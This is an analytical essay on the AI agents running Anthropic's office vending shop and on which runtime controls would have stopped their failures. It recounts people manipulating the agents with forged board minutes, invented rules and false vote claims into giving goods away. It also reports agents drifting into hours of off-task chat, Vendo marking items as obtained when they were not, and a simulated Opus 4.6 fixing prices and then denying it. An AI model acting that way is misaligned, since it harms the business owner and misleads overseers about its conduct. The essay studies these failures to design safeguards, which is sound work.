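On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. The founders once detected this drift after the fact by grouping all the recorded messages by similarity and finding a cluster of such messages. Otherwise they mostly skim the logs, sometimes with help from a model, and say they probably miss things. A limit on messages between the agents when no customer was waiting would have ended these conversations much sooner.

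A later incident shows why an instruction from another agent is a poor substitute for a runtime monitor. Seymour told Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius had already started the checkout and finished it before reading the message. To prevent this, a monitor would have to block the purchase until the two agents had agreed on who would buy the item.

### Onions, votes and forged minutes

Claudius and Seymour remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. Another employee then told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Few developers would have thought of that law, but a rule requiring a person to approve any agreement about future prices would have stopped the agents from agreeing on their own.

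In another case, an employee reported thefts from the refrigerator, and Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A list of permitted actions that left out hiring would have ruled this out.

The vote on Seymour's name went wrong because Claudius accepted claims about how other people had voted. According to Andon Labs' founders, one suggestion gained 164,000 votes after an employee convinced Claudius that Apple's chief executive had pledged the votes of his entire staff. Another employee persuaded Claudius that the vote was to choose its chief executive, and briefly held that position. Provenance easily solves the first problem, because code can count one vote for each Slack account, but it would not have corrected Claudius's mistake about what the vote was for.

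The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how Anthropic also let outsiders test both versions of the shop in November 2025. The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7. After more than 140 messages, a reporter persuaded Claudius to make everything free for two hours. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. A reporter had to approve each purchase, but this did not prevent the losses. However, a journalist testing an AI has less reason than a shop owner to refuse a purchase.

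The second version used Sonnet 4.5, included Seymour and could place orders of up to $80 on its own. This time the reporter posted forged board minutes suspending Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated, and Seymour demanded confirmation. After the agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

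The $80 limit applied to purchases, not prices. A price floor in the checkout software would have stopped all of these giveaways, whatever the agents believed. The minutes came from a customer, and a source label recording this might also have helped, because it would have stayed the same however long the agents talked. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that Claudius lost track of its priorities because its context had filled up. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the Claude models it offers to users.

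### How much the newer model explains

Anthropic changed the model, the prompts, the tools and the management over the same period, with no clear break between the phases. Its employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. It is therefore impossible to tell how much each of these contributed to the improvement in profits. In the newspaper's test, a newer model with a supervisor still gave everything away under determined pressure.

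Simulations give some idea of what the model alone can contribute. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a simulated vending business for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. On a later leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 averaged about $11,200 and GPT-6 Astra about $15,500. These figures cover only newer models, so they don't show how much of the shop's improvement came from replacing Sonnet 3.7.

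The founders do credit newer models with some of the later progress. They said in 2026 that, with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius was better at avoiding low quotes and needed less supervision from Seymour, which now handled new projects. One of them, Lukas Petersson, also told Fortune that he doubted humans could run the vending machine much better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives no sales figures to support this claim, and Petersson's company builds such systems.

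The same article describes a newer agent, Vendo, that took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists. It refused requests for firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. But while handling dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as obtained when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods only just arrived in time. An output contract could have required a supplier's order number before Vendo marked an item as obtained, which would have exposed the problem days earlier.

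A more capable model can also cause new problems. In a version of the simulation with competing shops, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices and steered rivals to expensive suppliers, then months later denied having done so. A price floor would allow all of this, and a drift detector that watched only profits would show an improvement. An auditor could disprove the denial from the trace, but stopping the cartel would require a rule against agreeing on prices with competitors.

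### Who writes the rules, and what they would block

Someone at Andon Labs or Anthropic would have had to write these rules before the shop opened. The founders say they built the first version in about three days and expected Claudius to choose snacks by analysing sales. They had not planned for special orders from customers, which drove most of the interest. Rules written for that plan would not have covered tungsten cubes or onion contracts.

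Other rules didn't require anyone to anticipate the cubes. Any shopkeeper could have specified the payment account, a minimum price and a limit on discounts. Andon Labs would still have had to add its wholesale prices to the inventory, and Anthropic, as the owner, to decide which discounts it would pay for.

Strict versions of these rules would also have blocked sensible sales. Selling a sandwich that cost $4 for $2 on its last day is better than throwing it away, but it breaks a price floor based on cost. A ban on free items would stop Claudius from replacing a damaged product. Seymour's rule, a margin of at least 50%, would have blocked the sale of a can at $3.00 if it cost $1.60, because the margin is only about 47%.

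A weekly limit on losses would be more practical. With a limit of $20, Claudius could clear out old sandwiches and replace a damaged drink, but it could not give away an $80 cube without asking a person. The software would have to count discounts, refunds, credits and free items against the same limit, or Claudius could again replace one kind of concession with another.
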